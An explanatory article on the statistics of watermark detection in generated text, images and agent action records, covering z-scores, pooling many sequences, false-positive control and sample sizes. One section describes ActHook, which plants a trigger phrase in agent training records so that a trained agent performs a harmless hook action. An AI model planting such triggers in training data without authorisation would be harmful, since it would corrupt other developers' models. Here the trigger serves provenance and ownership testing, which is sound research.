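# Detecting a watermark across many generated sequences: pooled evidence and the square-root rule

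## How a detector scores a single sequence

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the operator of a generative AI model builds into the model's output as it is generated. People do not notice the pattern, but a program that has the right secret number, called the key, can measure it. Operators use watermarks to recognise their own model's output later, whether to label AI-generated text or to find out if someone has trained another model on it. Google uses one such scheme, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini assistant.

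The detector is the program that measures the watermark's pattern, and it scores one sequence at a time. A sequence here is one generated item, which can be a text, an image, or a record of an agent's or robot's actions. A short or predictable sequence often scores too low to show whether it is watermarked, so an investigator may want to add up the scores of many sequences. The strength of that combined evidence depends on how single scores are distributed with and without a watermark. Researchers have worked this out most fully for text.

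### Tokens, sampling and the key

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 or more. At each position the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Sampling uses random numbers, which a watermark replaces or supplements with numbers that look random but are computed from the key.

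Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*. A hash function takes the key and the last few tokens and returns a seed for a random number generator. The generator's output assigns each candidate for the next token a colour in one scheme, or a number between 0 and 1 in another. The same key and preceding tokens always produce the same values, so anyone with the key can recompute them from the finished text without running the model. To anyone without the key, the values look random.

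Because the values depend on neighbouring tokens, not position in the text, deleting a sentence changes the values of only the few tokens just after the cut. The drawbacks are that altering one token also changes the values of the tokens that follow it within the window, and that a repeated phrase gets the same values each time. A window of three tokens is common. SynthID-Text also derives its seeds from recent tokens and a key (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026, *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*), but it then picks each token by a knockout tournament among candidates.

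### The green-list detector

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely studied scheme. At each position, the seeded generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual, so green tokens appear more often. A cruder version in the same paper bans red tokens altogether, which ruins the text wherever only one continuation makes sense. For example, "Barack" almost always needs "Obama" after it, but "Obama" would often be on the red list. If the software only adds δ to the green tokens, it can still choose "Obama" when it is red.

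The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts. If G of the T tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count under chance. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with γ at 0.25, a text of 36 tokens contains 28 green ones, where chance would give 9. The formula yields about 7.3 (they print 7.4). Fewer than one unwatermarked text in a trillion would score that high.

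"Chance" here refers to the null hypothesis, or null for short, that the sequence came from a source that did not use the key under test. The source could be a person or another company's model, and nobody has a probability model for all such sources. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows why the detector doesn't need one. The text is treated as fixed, and all the randomness comes from the key. If the text's author did not use the key, the green lists behave like random draws unrelated to the text, so each token is green with probability γ, independently of the others. Under the null, G therefore has mean γT and variance Tγ(1−γ), and z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whoever wrote the text.

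### The Gumbel-max detector

The second detector belongs to a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 and that Lattimore (2026) summarizes in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*. The seeded generator gives each candidate token its own number u between 0 and 1. The software then computes u^(1/p) for each candidate, where p is the model's probability for that candidate, and picks the one with the largest result. Suppose two candidates have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and u values 0.5 and 0.9. The first gets 0.5^(1/0.7) = 0.37 and the second gets 0.9^(1/0.3) = 0.70, so the software picks the less likely candidate because of its higher u.

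Averaged over keys, choosing the token with the largest u^(1/p) selects each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. Making u^(1/p) as large as possible is the same as making −ln(u)/p as small as possible, and for random u that quantity behaves like an exponential waiting time with rate p. Because the rates of all the tokens add up to 1, each token has probability p of having the shortest waiting time. The green-list scheme, by contrast, shifts the probabilities at every position where more than one token is plausible.

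For detection, the program recomputes the u of each token that actually appears and adds up

S = −Σ ln(1−u).

The winning token in the example contributes −ln(0.1), or 2.3. Under the null hypothesis, the numbers u are uniform between 0 and 1, so each term follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the sum S over T tokens follows a gamma distribution with shape T and scale 1. The mean and variance of S are both T, so z = (S − T) / √T puts this score on the same scale as the green-list score.

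The gamma distribution also gives exact probabilities. Fernandez and colleagues recommend it over the normal approximation, which is inaccurate on short texts. At 60 tokens, S has to exceed 79.5 to flag only 1% of unwatermarked texts. The normal approximation would put the limit at 78.0, which would flag about 1.5% of them.

### From a score to a decision

The p-value of a score is the probability of a score at least that high under the null. An investigator fixes a threshold and flags every sequence that scores above it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked cases that the test flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR), or power, is the share of watermarked cases that it flags. For a normally distributed z, a threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%, and a threshold of 4 gives about 0.003%.

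Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a TPR means little without its FPR. Omidi and colleagues report that SynthID-Text has a TPR of 85% at an FPR of 1% for texts of 400 tokens, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. Some papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC) that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a random watermarked sequence scores higher than a random unwatermarked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including those too lax to justify accusing a student of cheating.

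The quantity that matters most in what follows is the per-sequence signal, μ: the mean z-score of a watermarked sequence. For the green-list detector, if watermarked tokens are green with average probability g,

μ = √T (g − γ) / √(γ(1−γ)).

For the Gumbel-max detector Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a paper from Meta on a watermark of this family, derive μ = √T (m − 1), where m is the mean contribution of a watermarked token. If watermarked scores also spread normally around μ with a standard deviation of about 1, then

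TPR ≈ Φ(μ − c),

where c is the threshold and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Neighbouring tokens in a generated text depend on each other, and Wang and colleagues allow for this with a factor that widens the spread of watermarked scores. In their tests on texts of 50 tokens, green-token counts followed the normal curve closely for both watermarked and unwatermarked text, apart from small deviations in the tails. Strict thresholds lie in the tails, so the normal approximation is more reliable at a false positive rate of 1% than at one in a million.

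### Why short and predictable sequences score low

Both formulas for μ contain the square root of the token count, T. Each token adds the same amount of signal on average, so the total signal grows in proportion to T, while its random scatter grows only in proportion to √T. A text four times as long therefore has twice the μ, and detection is weaker on very short texts. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) compares several schemes on texts of 4 to 20 tokens, where the green-list scheme performs worse than the Gumbel-max scheme. The results also differ between the two language models tested, which the paper attributes to a difference in entropy.

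Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A token to which the model gave probability 1 carries no evidence of a watermark, because its score has the same distribution as under the null. In the green-list scheme, no bias can change the outcome, so the token is green with probability γ. In the Gumbel-max scheme, the token is chosen whatever its u is, so its u is uniform and its mean contribution is 1. Lattimore concludes more generally that a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities intact is impossible without entropy.

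A token adds evidence when the model has more than one candidate to choose from. Fernandez and colleagues prove that a winning token with probability p contributes, on average, the harmonic number of 1/p. When 1/p is a whole number n, this is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 1.5 for an even choice between two candidates and 2.08 for an even choice among four. With a green list at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, two equally likely candidates are both green a quarter of the time and both red a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, the bias raises the green candidate's probability to 88%, so the overall chance of a green token is 69%. If the model's probability is spread thinly over a great many tokens, the chance rises to 88%.

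Text with lower entropy must be longer to provide the same evidence. The Gumbel-max sum has a mean of at least T + 0.645H, where H is the sum of −p ln p over the tokens of the text and p is the probability of each chosen token. Dividing the surplus, 0.645H, by √T gives a lower bound on μ that is proportional to the average entropy per token times √T. If the average entropy halves, the text must therefore be four times as long to keep the same bound, which agrees with Aaronson's own estimate of the tokens needed, as Lattimore reports it.

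Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 news-like texts of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, a z of 8.4, and 98.4% of them passed the detection threshold of z = 4. When the quarter with the lowest entropy was excluded, all the rest passed. Their examples of failure include an ice-hockey report full of templated dates and times, which scored 2.40, and a passage that the model had evidently memorised, down to a footballer's quotation, which scored −1.13.

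News-like continuation is a favourable case for detection, though. With γ = 0.25 and a weaker bias of δ = 1, Kirchenbauer and colleagues still detected 73% of their texts at a threshold of 4. Fernandez and colleagues used the same two settings for a chatbot's answers to ordinary instructions and detected only 2% of them. Their test was stricter, with an FPR of 0.001%, and they could score only about 150 tokens per answer, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the whole gap. Chat models' next tokens tend to be more predictable, and Fernandez and colleagues made them more predictable still by using a lower sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

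Detection also varies by language. Sander and colleagues asked a model for answers of 50 to 150 words and detected the watermark in 63.3% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detection rate ranged from 51% in Japanese to 83% in Arabic, a difference they attribute mainly to entropy.

Computer code is among the hardest material because syntax dictates so many of the tokens. *CATMark* (2025) reports that the green-list detector then finds fewer green tokens, which lowers z-scores and leads to missed watermarks. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) places tasks that restrict what a text may contain between code and free writing. It adds that entropy measured token by token can understate the freedom in a text as a whole. A sentence may have many acceptable wordings even if each word has few alternatives once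 the sentence has begun. Both detectors described here work token by token and cannot use that extra freedom.

### A weak watermark in numbers

Suppose a watermarked text has 60 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each position, and 56.5% of the tokens come out green on average. Chance would give 30 green tokens and the watermark gives 33.9. The standard deviation under the null is √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.87, so

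μ = (33.9 − 30) / 3.87 = 1.01,

or about 1. Nothing about this is far-fetched. At δ = 2, it is roughly what one would get if 20 of the 60 tokens were even choices between two candidates and the other 40 were certain. The Gumbel-max detector would need about 15 such choices: each adds 0.5 to the sum on average, which makes a surplus of 7.5 against a standard deviation of √60 = 7.75.

At an FPR of 1% the threshold is 2.33, which lies 1.33 standard deviations above the watermarked mean. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that much about 9% of the time:

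TPR ≈ Φ(1 − 2.33) = Φ(−1.33) ≈ 0.09.

The number of green tokens is a whole number, so an exact test cannot have an FPR of exactly 1%. Flagging texts with 40 or more green tokens gives an FPR of 0.7% and a TPR of 7%, and flagging those with 39 or more gives 1.4% and 11.5%. The AUC for μ = 1 is 0.76, which suggests a better detector than the 9% detection rate does. With the same share of green tokens, a text would need about 320 tokens to have a 50% chance of being detected.

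A negative result on one such text is almost no evidence that the text is unwatermarked, because the test returns a negative for at least 99% of unwatermarked texts and at least 91% of watermarked ones.

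## The square-root prediction and its assumptions

At an FPR of 1%, a single 60-token text with μ = 1 escapes detection about 91% of the time. Suppose an investigator has N such texts from the same source and scores each of them with the same key. The pooled score combines the results:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / √N.

The investigator flags the whole batch if Z exceeds the threshold, so the FPR and TPR now refer to batches instead of single texts.

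### Deriving the rule

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so N watermarked scores add up to Nμ on average. For independent scores, the variances add up too. Under the null each score has variance 1, which gives the sum a variance of N and a standard deviation of √N. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of a watermarked z-score. Dividing by √N then gives

- under the null: mean 0, standard deviation 1;
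- with the watermark: mean μ√N, standard deviation σ₁.

Under the square-root rule, the mean of the pooled score is μ√N, so it grows with the square root of the number of texts. Within one text, μ grows with the square root of the token count for the same reason. If ten texts have 60 scored tokens each, their pooled score equals the z-score of all 600 tokens taken together.

Since the pooled score has a standard deviation of 1 under the null whatever N is, the threshold stays the same too. Call it z_α, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, where α is the chosen FPR. At 1% it is 2.33. If the pooled score of watermarked texts is also roughly normal, then

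TPR = Φ((μ√N − z_α) / σ₁).

With μ = 1 and σ₁ = 1, the formula predicts these detection rates at an FPR of 1%:

| Texts (N) | Mean pooled score | Mean minus threshold | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.33 | 9% |
| 4 | 2.00 | −0.33 | 37% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.84 | 80% |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.67 | 95% |
| 25 | 5.00 | 2.67 | 99.6% |

Setting σ₁ to 1 is reasonable for this example. If the tokens are independent, a text in which 56.5% of tokens are green on average has a σ₁ of 0.99, and the Gumbel-max text with 15 even choices has a σ₁ of 1.03. Dependence between tokens and differences in entropy between texts both increase σ₁. A larger σ₁ lowers the TPR when the mean pooled score is above the threshold and raises it when the mean is below. With σ₁ = 1.5, the TPR would be 41% at N = 4 and 87% at N = 16.

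Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the same rule for robots in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*. They watermark the random noise from which a control model generates a robot's movements and score each rollout (one recorded attempt at a task). Their TPR formula averages the variances of watermarked and unwatermarked scores, so it is exact only when the two variances are equal. With a standard deviation of 1 for unwatermarked scores and σ₁ = 1.5 for watermarked scores, the formula would give a TPR of 79% at N = 16 instead of 87%.

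### Why errors fall exponentially

Going from 16 texts to 64 only doubles the mean pooled score, from 4 to 8, but it reduces the error rates much more. Suppose the investigator sets the threshold halfway between 0 and μ√N, which makes false positives and misses equally likely. The probability of each error then falls from 2.3% with 16 texts, where the threshold is 2, to 0.003% with 64 texts, where the threshold is 4. This is a reduction by a factor of about 700.

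The probability that a normally distributed score is more than x standard deviations above its mean falls roughly as exp(−x²/2). Here x grows as √N, so x² grows as N, and the error probability falls exponentially in N.

If the investigator holds the FPR at 1% instead, only the misses become rarer as N grows. The Chernoff–Stein lemma shows that when both distributions are known, the miss probability of the best test falls roughly as e^(−ND), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the null and watermarked distributions. D is the average, under the null, of the logarithm of the null density divided by the watermarked density. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart, D is μ²/2, and the pooled score achieves this rate.

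At μ = 1, each additional text therefore multiplies the miss rate by e^(−1/2), or 0.61, in the long run. The improvement is slower at practical batch sizes. The 26th text cuts the miss rate by about 26%, compared with 39% in the long run. At N = 25 the miss rate is 0.37%, about a thousand times e^(−12.5), so the TPR formula is much better for planning than the exponential rate.

Exponential decay doesn't require normal scores. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, watermark images by generating several candidates and using a key to choose which one to release. Their detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores over a batch. Let m₀ be the mean score of unwatermarked images and m₁ that of watermarked ones. For any threshold τ between m₀ and m₁, they use Hoeffding's inequality to show that

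FPR ≤ exp(−2N(τ − m₀)²) and 1 − TPR ≤ exp(−2N(m₁ − τ)²).

These bounds hold for every N and for any distribution of independent scores between 0 and 1, but they are loose. For the green tokens in 64 texts from the example, with the threshold halfway between the two means, the inequality limits the FPR to at most 0.03%, about ten times the value from the normal curve.

Yossef and colleagues prove that if an image watermarking scheme only chooses among k finished images, its true positive rate on a single image is at most k times its false positive rate. With eight candidates and a false positive rate of 1%, such a scheme detects at most 8% of watermarked images when each is tested alone, so pooling is essential.

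### What a valid false-positive rate requires

The FPR depends only on how the pooled score is distributed when the sequences carry no watermark. So an investigator can be badly wrong about μ and still have a valid test, provided that the null scores meet the following conditions.

The null scores must have mean 0, because pooling multiplies a bias by √N just as it multiplies a signal. If scores from an unwatermarked source average 0.1, the mean pooled score of 100 sequences is 1, and a test with a nominal FPR of 1% flags 9% of that source's batches. The null scores must also have standard deviation 1, but an error there has the same effect at any batch size. A true value of 1.1 raises the FPR from 1% to 1.7%.

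The null scores must also be independent so that their sum has variance N. If they tend to be high together, perhaps because the texts share phrases, the pooled score varies more than the threshold allows for.

The investigator has to choose N before looking at the results. Someone who tests after half the planned sequences, and again at the end if the first test fails, has two chances to cross the threshold by luck. At a threshold of 2.33, this raises the FPR from 1% to 1.7%. Someone who adds sequences without limit and tests after each one will eventually cross any fixed threshold, even with no watermark present.

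Finally, the threshold has to come from the true upper tail of the pooled score's null distribution. Taking it from the normal curve instead introduces an error that depends heavily on how strict the test is.

### How accurate the normal curve is

According to the central limit theorem, the standardized sum of many independent terms with the same distribution and a finite variance is approximately normal, whatever the shape of that distribution. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error. For n terms with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let β be the mean of the absolute value cubed. The probability that the standardized sum is at most x then differs from Φ(x), at any x, by no more than

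Cβ / √n.

Mathematicians have spent decades lowering the constant C. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities*, brought it below 0.4748. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) gives 0.4690 for every n. It also proves that 0.4097, the lowest value possible, is enough once n is extremely large.

Even with the best constant, the bound would be too weak for setting thresholds. In the Gumbel-max detector, each token's contribution minus 1 has β = 2.41 under the null. For ten texts of 60 tokens, n is 600 and the bound is 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. Under this bound, a test with a nominal FPR of 1% could have a true FPR as high as 5.6%. Guaranteeing an error below one in a million would take more than a trillion tokens.

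The actual error is much smaller, because the theorem has to cover the worst possible distribution at its worst point. For a smooth distribution, most of the error comes from skewness, meaning a longer tail on one side. Using the first-order correction in He and Cheng, the probability that the standardized sum exceeds x is approximately

1 − Φ(x) + κ(x² − 1)φ(x) / (6√n),

where κ is the mean cube of a term and φ is the normal density. For the Gumbel-max detector κ is 2, so high sums are more common than the normal curve predicts. In the far tail, 1 − Φ(x) is roughly φ(x)/x. The correction as a proportion of that probability therefore grows roughly as x³, and doubling the threshold makes the relative error about eight times as large.

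Because the exact null distribution of the Gumbel-max sum is known, one can calculate the FPR that a normal threshold really gives for 60-token texts:

| Texts pooled | FPR when the normal curve gives 1% | FPR when the normal curve gives 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 24 in a million |
| 10 | 1.16% | 3.6 in a million |
| 100 | 1.05% | 1.6 in a million |

Pooling more sequences makes the normal approximation more accurate, but a strict threshold requires pooling many more. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate (FPR) makes little difference to a test with a 1% FPR, but it is 500 times as large as an FPR of one in a million.

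Fernandez and colleagues ran a million tests for each detector and window length on unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. At low nominal FPRs, the threshold from the normal approximation flagged far more passages than it should have. Using exact distributions reduced the excess. The rest came from repeated phrases, which break the independence assumption, and almost disappeared when they scored each repeated pair of context and token only once.

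The exact distributions also apply to batches if the tokens are independent under the null hypothesis. The Gumbel-max sum then follows a gamma distribution whose shape parameter is the batch's total token count, and the total green count follows a binomial distribution.

An exact threshold matters even more for a newer Gumbel-max detector that Lattimore proposes. It gives each token a score based on 1/√(1−u), up to a cap, so a few tokens with u close to 1 can dominate the sum. A high cap makes the scores very skewed, so the sum approaches a normal distribution more slowly. Lattimore therefore defines the threshold using the sum's exact null distribution.

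No such formula exists for the robot watermark, so Liu and colleagues estimate the tail from wrong keys. They scored 300 rollouts with 1,024 wrong keys and formed 200,000 groups of 16 by resampling. At the threshold that one wrong key in 1,000 passed, a fitted normal curve predicted 0.94 in 1,000. This close agreement only weakly supports their thresholds for one in a million and one in a billion, which extend the fitted curve well beyond the data. They label these figures as model-based.

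### What the predicted detection rate requires

The predicted TPR depends on the watermarked scores as well as on the threshold. Independence has a more limited role here than under the null. The pooled score still has a mean of μ√N when the watermarked scores are correlated, because means add whether or not scores are independent. But their correlation changes the spread around that mean from σ₁, so the TPR formula gives the wrong answer.

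Assuming normality is less demanding for the TPR than for the FPR, because a TPR such as 80% or 95% does not depend on the far tail. Wang and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for green-token counts within a single watermarked text, assuming that the dependence between tokens fades exponentially with distance.

The rule also assumes the signal is stable across sequences. If it varies, μ stands for the average signal in the batch, and adding texts can lower that average. Sixteen watermarked texts with μ = 1 have a mean pooled score of 4. Adding 48 unwatermarked texts by mistake reduces the score to 2, and the TPR drops from 95% to 37%. An extra text raises the mean pooled score only if its signal is more than about half the average so far.

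Variation between texts can lower the TPR even when the average signal stays the same. Suppose each text is equally likely to have a mean score of 2 or 0. The average signal is still 1, but σ₁ rises to about 1.41, and the TPR at N = 16 falls from 95% to 88%.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking*, show how pooling more scores can make detection worse if the signal weakens as scores are added. They apply n keys to the same text and add up the n scores. Assuming independent scores with equal variances and equal mean shifts, they derive a signal-to-noise ratio that grows as √n. But the more keys there are, the fewer tokens all of them favour, so in their model the signal per key shrinks geometrically as n increases. If each extra key reduced that signal by 10%, the signal-to-noise ratio would peak at about five keys and would be lower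 with 20 keys than with one. Adding a separate text does not weaken the signal in the others in this way.

Above all, μ must be positive. When μ is 0, the formula becomes

TPR = Φ(−z_α / σ₁),

which does not contain N. With σ₁ = 1, the test flags 1% of batches whether they hold one sequence or a million, the same as for unwatermarked material. A signal of 0.1, in contrast, gives a TPR of 80% with 1,000 sequences.

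The signal can be zero even though the model is watermarked. In the image scheme, the key assigns fixed scores to broad categories of image content. Yossef and colleagues point out that their single-image detection guarantee holds on average over keys, and that watermarked images need not have a higher mean score than unwatermarked ones under every key. If the key in use does not separate the means, pooling more images will not help detect the watermark.

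A zero signal can also come from measuring in the wrong place. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect the watermark in Anthropic's Claude models without the key. The published test asks a model to copy a short context and then choose one of four words, since a watermark should shift the choice in a way that depends on the context. But SynthID-Text leaves a token unwatermarked if its context has occurred before. On a small open model, Desyatirikov changed the software so that contexts in the prompt counted as earlier occurrences. Copying the context then switched off the watermark at the word being measured. The test statistic was 9 with the standard software, 1 with the changed version, and 1 with no watermark. The experiment shows that a watermarked model can go undetected by this test at any sample size, but it does not show that Claude works this way.

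In the same experiments, a weak version of the watermark that used one key instead of nine went mostly undetected even with 1,000 samples for each combination of sentence and context. With two keys, ten samples were enough to detect it. The one-key version did produce a signal, but the test compared that signal with the variation between sentences, which repeated sampling of the same sentences does not reduce.

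## How many sequences to collect

Solving the detection-rate formula for N gives the number of sequences an investigator needs. Let z_β be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability equal to the wanted TPR. For a TPR of 95% it is 1.64. With σ₁ = 1, the test reaches the wanted TPR when μ√N − z_α is at least z_β, so

N ≥ ((z_α + z_β) / μ)².

For a TPR of 95%, the formula gives these numbers:

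| FPR | μ = 1 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 64 | 395 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 90 | 561 |
| 1 in a million | 41 | 164 | 1,024 |

The number of sequences needed, N, depends far more on the strength of the signal than on the strictness of the test. Halving μ quadruples N, whereas an FPR 10,000 times lower multiplies N by only 2.6, because z_α² grows roughly as 2 ln(1/α). The number of tokens needed in a single text also grows with ln(1/α), according to Aaronson's estimate as Lattimore reports it. At μ = 1 and an FPR of 1%, raising the TPR from 95% to 99% increases N only from 16 to 22.

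If σ₁ is not 1, it multiplies z_β in the formula. A σ₁ of 1.5 raises the first entry in the table from 16 to 23. The entries in the table are for independent sequences, so an investigator whose sequences resemble each other needs more.

### What a failed test means

At an FPR of 1%, a single sequence gives a TPR of 95% only if μ is about 4. Most short texts have a much lower μ, so a negative result at N = 1 is weak evidence that the source is not watermarked. Suppose an investigator thinks a source is as likely to be watermarked as not, and that its μ would be 1 if it were. After a negative result on one text, the probability of a watermark is still 48%. It falls to 39% if the negative result comes from four pooled texts, and to 5% if it comes from 16.

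The last figure assumes that a watermark would give μ = 1. If μ is only 0.2, a test of 16 sequences misses the watermark 94% of the time. A negative result is therefore more informative if the investigator also reports the smallest μ that the test would probably have detected, which is (z_α + z_β)/√N. At an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 95%, this is 3.97 for one sequence, 0.99 for 16 and 0.40 for 100.

Besides deciding whether the test passes, the pooled score Z gives an upper limit on μ. With σ₁ = 1, the upper 95% confidence limit is (Z + 1.64)/√N. A pooled score of 1 fails the test whether it comes from one text or from 16. With one text the limit is 2.6, so the watermark could still be strong. With 16 it is 0.66, which is evidence against a μ of 1 but not against a weaker signal.

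### Estimating the signal from a pilot sample

To use the formula, the investigator needs an estimate of μ. The direct way to get one is to generate M sequences with the watermarked model, score them and average their z-scores. This average has a standard error of σ₁/√M, and the standard deviation of the z-scores estimates σ₁.

Because N is proportional to 1/μ², a small percentage error in μ produces an error about twice as large in N, in the opposite direction. With M = 20, μ = 1 and σ₁ = 1, the standard error of the estimate of μ is 0.22, and 95% of pilots give an estimate between 0.56 and 1.44. An investigator would collect 50 sequences with an estimate of 0.56, but only 8 with an estimate of 1.44.

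Overestimating μ is the more harmful error because the investigator then collects too few sequences. If the true μ is 1 but the pilot gives 1.22, the investigator collects 11 sequences instead of 16, and the TPR is 84% instead of 95%. A cautious investigator can calculate N from a lower confidence limit for μ instead of the pilot average. Subtracting 0.84 standard errors from the average gives a limit that is below the true μ in 80% of pilots. For a pilot average of 1 from 20 sequences, the limit is 0.81 and N rises from 16 to 24.

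When the signal is weak, a pilot needs many sequences. A pilot as large as the main test has μ√M near 4, so its standard error is about a quarter of μ, and the resulting N is uncertain by about half. At μ = 0.2, even that rough estimate takes 395 sequences. An operator who records the model's probabilities during generation can estimate μ more precisely by calculating each token's expected score, which removes the randomness of the key.

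The pilot also has to resemble the material under test in length, language, task and sampling temperature. A lower temperature weakens the signal, as *Signature filtering* (2026) notes. The investigator should not estimate μ from the suspect sequences and then pool those scores in the final test. The first scores would influence how many more sequences the investigator collects, which can raise the FPR. Using fresh sequences for the final test avoids this problem.

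### Many short texts or one long one

In theory only the total number of tokens matters, so 16 texts of 60 tokens are as good as one of 960. In practice, if the seed depends on the previous three tokens, the detector cannot score the first three tokens of each text. The 16 short texts then have 912 usable tokens and the long one has 957, which makes their pooled score about 2% lower. Splitting the same 960 tokens into texts of 10 tokens would make it about 16% lower.

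A single long text has a different weakness because all the evidence depends on one topic and one style. If the text is a list of fixtures or a standard contract, most of its tokens are predictable, so the whole sample provides little evidence. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, add that a model's next-token predictions may become nearly certain in long generations, which weakens ordinary tests. Short texts from varied prompts spread this risk, though several answers to the same prompt may share phrases.

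When investigators can choose the prompts, increasing the entropy of the text helps detection more than increasing its length by the same factor. For example, 1,000 tokens of free writing can provide as much evidence as 4,000 tokens from a task with half the entropy.

### A sample-size theorem for agents

The same arithmetic applies to records of an agent's actions, which developers use to train new agents. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposes ActHook, a watermark that shows whether someone has used a collection of these records without permission. The owner inserts a harmless extra action (the hook), such as printing the version number of a software library, into 5% of the records. The owner then adds a fixed phrase, such as "It is an interesting question.", to the prompts of those records. An agent trained on the collection tends to perform the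 hook when its prompt contains the phrase. To test a suspect agent, the owner runs it with and without the phrase and compares how often the hook appears.

Let q₀ be the hook rate without the phrase and q₁ the rate with it. According to the theorem, the wanted error rates require no more than

n = (z_α√(q₀(1−q₀)) + z_β√(q₁(1−q₁)))² / (q₁ − q₀)²

runs. This is the sample-size formula in different units. Each run scores 0 or 1, μ is the difference in rates divided by √(q₀(1−q₀)), and σ₁ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the phrase raises the hook rate from 10% to 30%, an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 95% take 53 runs. If it raises the rate only to 20%, they take 184. Halving the effect multiplies n by about 3.5 here instead of 4, because the standard deviation with the phrase also shrinks.

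These numbers are low estimates. The threshold in the proof assumes that the owner already knows q₀. If the owner has to estimate q₀ from an equal number of runs without the phrase, both rates are noisy, and the first example takes 90 runs with the phrase and 90 without. The normal approximation also fails when n is very small. For example, if a hook appears in 80% of runs with the phrase and never without it, the formula gives n = 1, but a single run misses the watermark 20% of the time.

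The proof also treats all runs as independent, even repeated runs of the same prompt. Some prompts lead to the hook more readily than others, and repeating one prompt gives no information about the rest. In the main experiment, Meng and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model eight times on a single prompt. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR ranged from 39% to 97% across three kinds of task and two kinds of hook. For a hook that could go anywhere in the record, the TPR was 97% on mathematics problems and 41% on software engineering.

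Adding prompts strengthened the evidence. For each prompt, Meng and colleagues compared the hook rate under the real phrase with the rate under a neutral one, "OK!", and ran a t-test on the differences. Because the test treats each prompt as the unit of evidence, repeated runs of one prompt need not be independent. For the software-engineering hook, the t-score was only 1.3 with two prompts but rose as they added more. More prompts can also largely make up for a signal weakened by further training of the agent on clean records.

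### Samples for the detector and candidates for the generator

Some watermarking schemes also draw samples during generation, and papers may use N for the number of those samples. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) describes a scheme for people who can request text from a model but cannot change its probabilities. For each stretch of text, the software requests m candidates, scores them with the key and normally keeps the highest-scoring one. The detector later scores only the tokens in the released text. Extra candidates therefore require more computation during generation, and an investigator can't add them later to get more evidence from existing texts.

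Bahri and Wieting prove a bound that contains both quantities. If each candidate is one token long and the released text has T independent tokens, then

AUC ≥ 1 / (1 + 1/(3Tλ²h²)), with λ = (m/(m+1) − 1/2) / ln m,

where h is the average entropy among the m sampled candidates. Since h cannot exceed ln m, the product λh stays below 1/2 however many candidates the software draws. For a text of 60 tokens, the guaranteed AUC is at most 0.83 with two candidates, 0.975 with 32 and 0.978 with any number. Doubling the text to 120 tokens brings it to 0.988 with 32 candidates. More tokens keep improving the guarantee after more candidates have almost stopped doing so.

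The limit is stricter when the generator chooses between whole images. Yossef and colleagues prove that with k candidates, the TPR for one image is at most k times the FPR. The detector can flag the released image only if it would flag at least one of the k candidates. Each candidate is an ordinary output of the model, so the detector flags it with a probability equal to the FPR. The probability that it flags at least one of the k candidates is therefore at most k times the FPR. This holds however the software scores or selects the images. At an FPR of one in a million, a TPR of 95% would require at least 950,000 candidates for every image released.

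This limit is much looser for a batch of images because the software chooses a candidate separately for each one. N images allow k^N combinations of candidates, so by the same argument the batch's TPR can be at most k^N times its FPR. With 32 candidates and five images, k^N is about 34 million, and the limit no longer matters.

In tests on the image model Stable Diffusion 2.1, Yossef and colleagues measured these TPRs at an FPR of 1%:

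| Candidates per image | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.9% | 52.3% | 69.7% |
| 16 | 8.6% | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| 32 | 13.5% | 97.3% | 99.7% |

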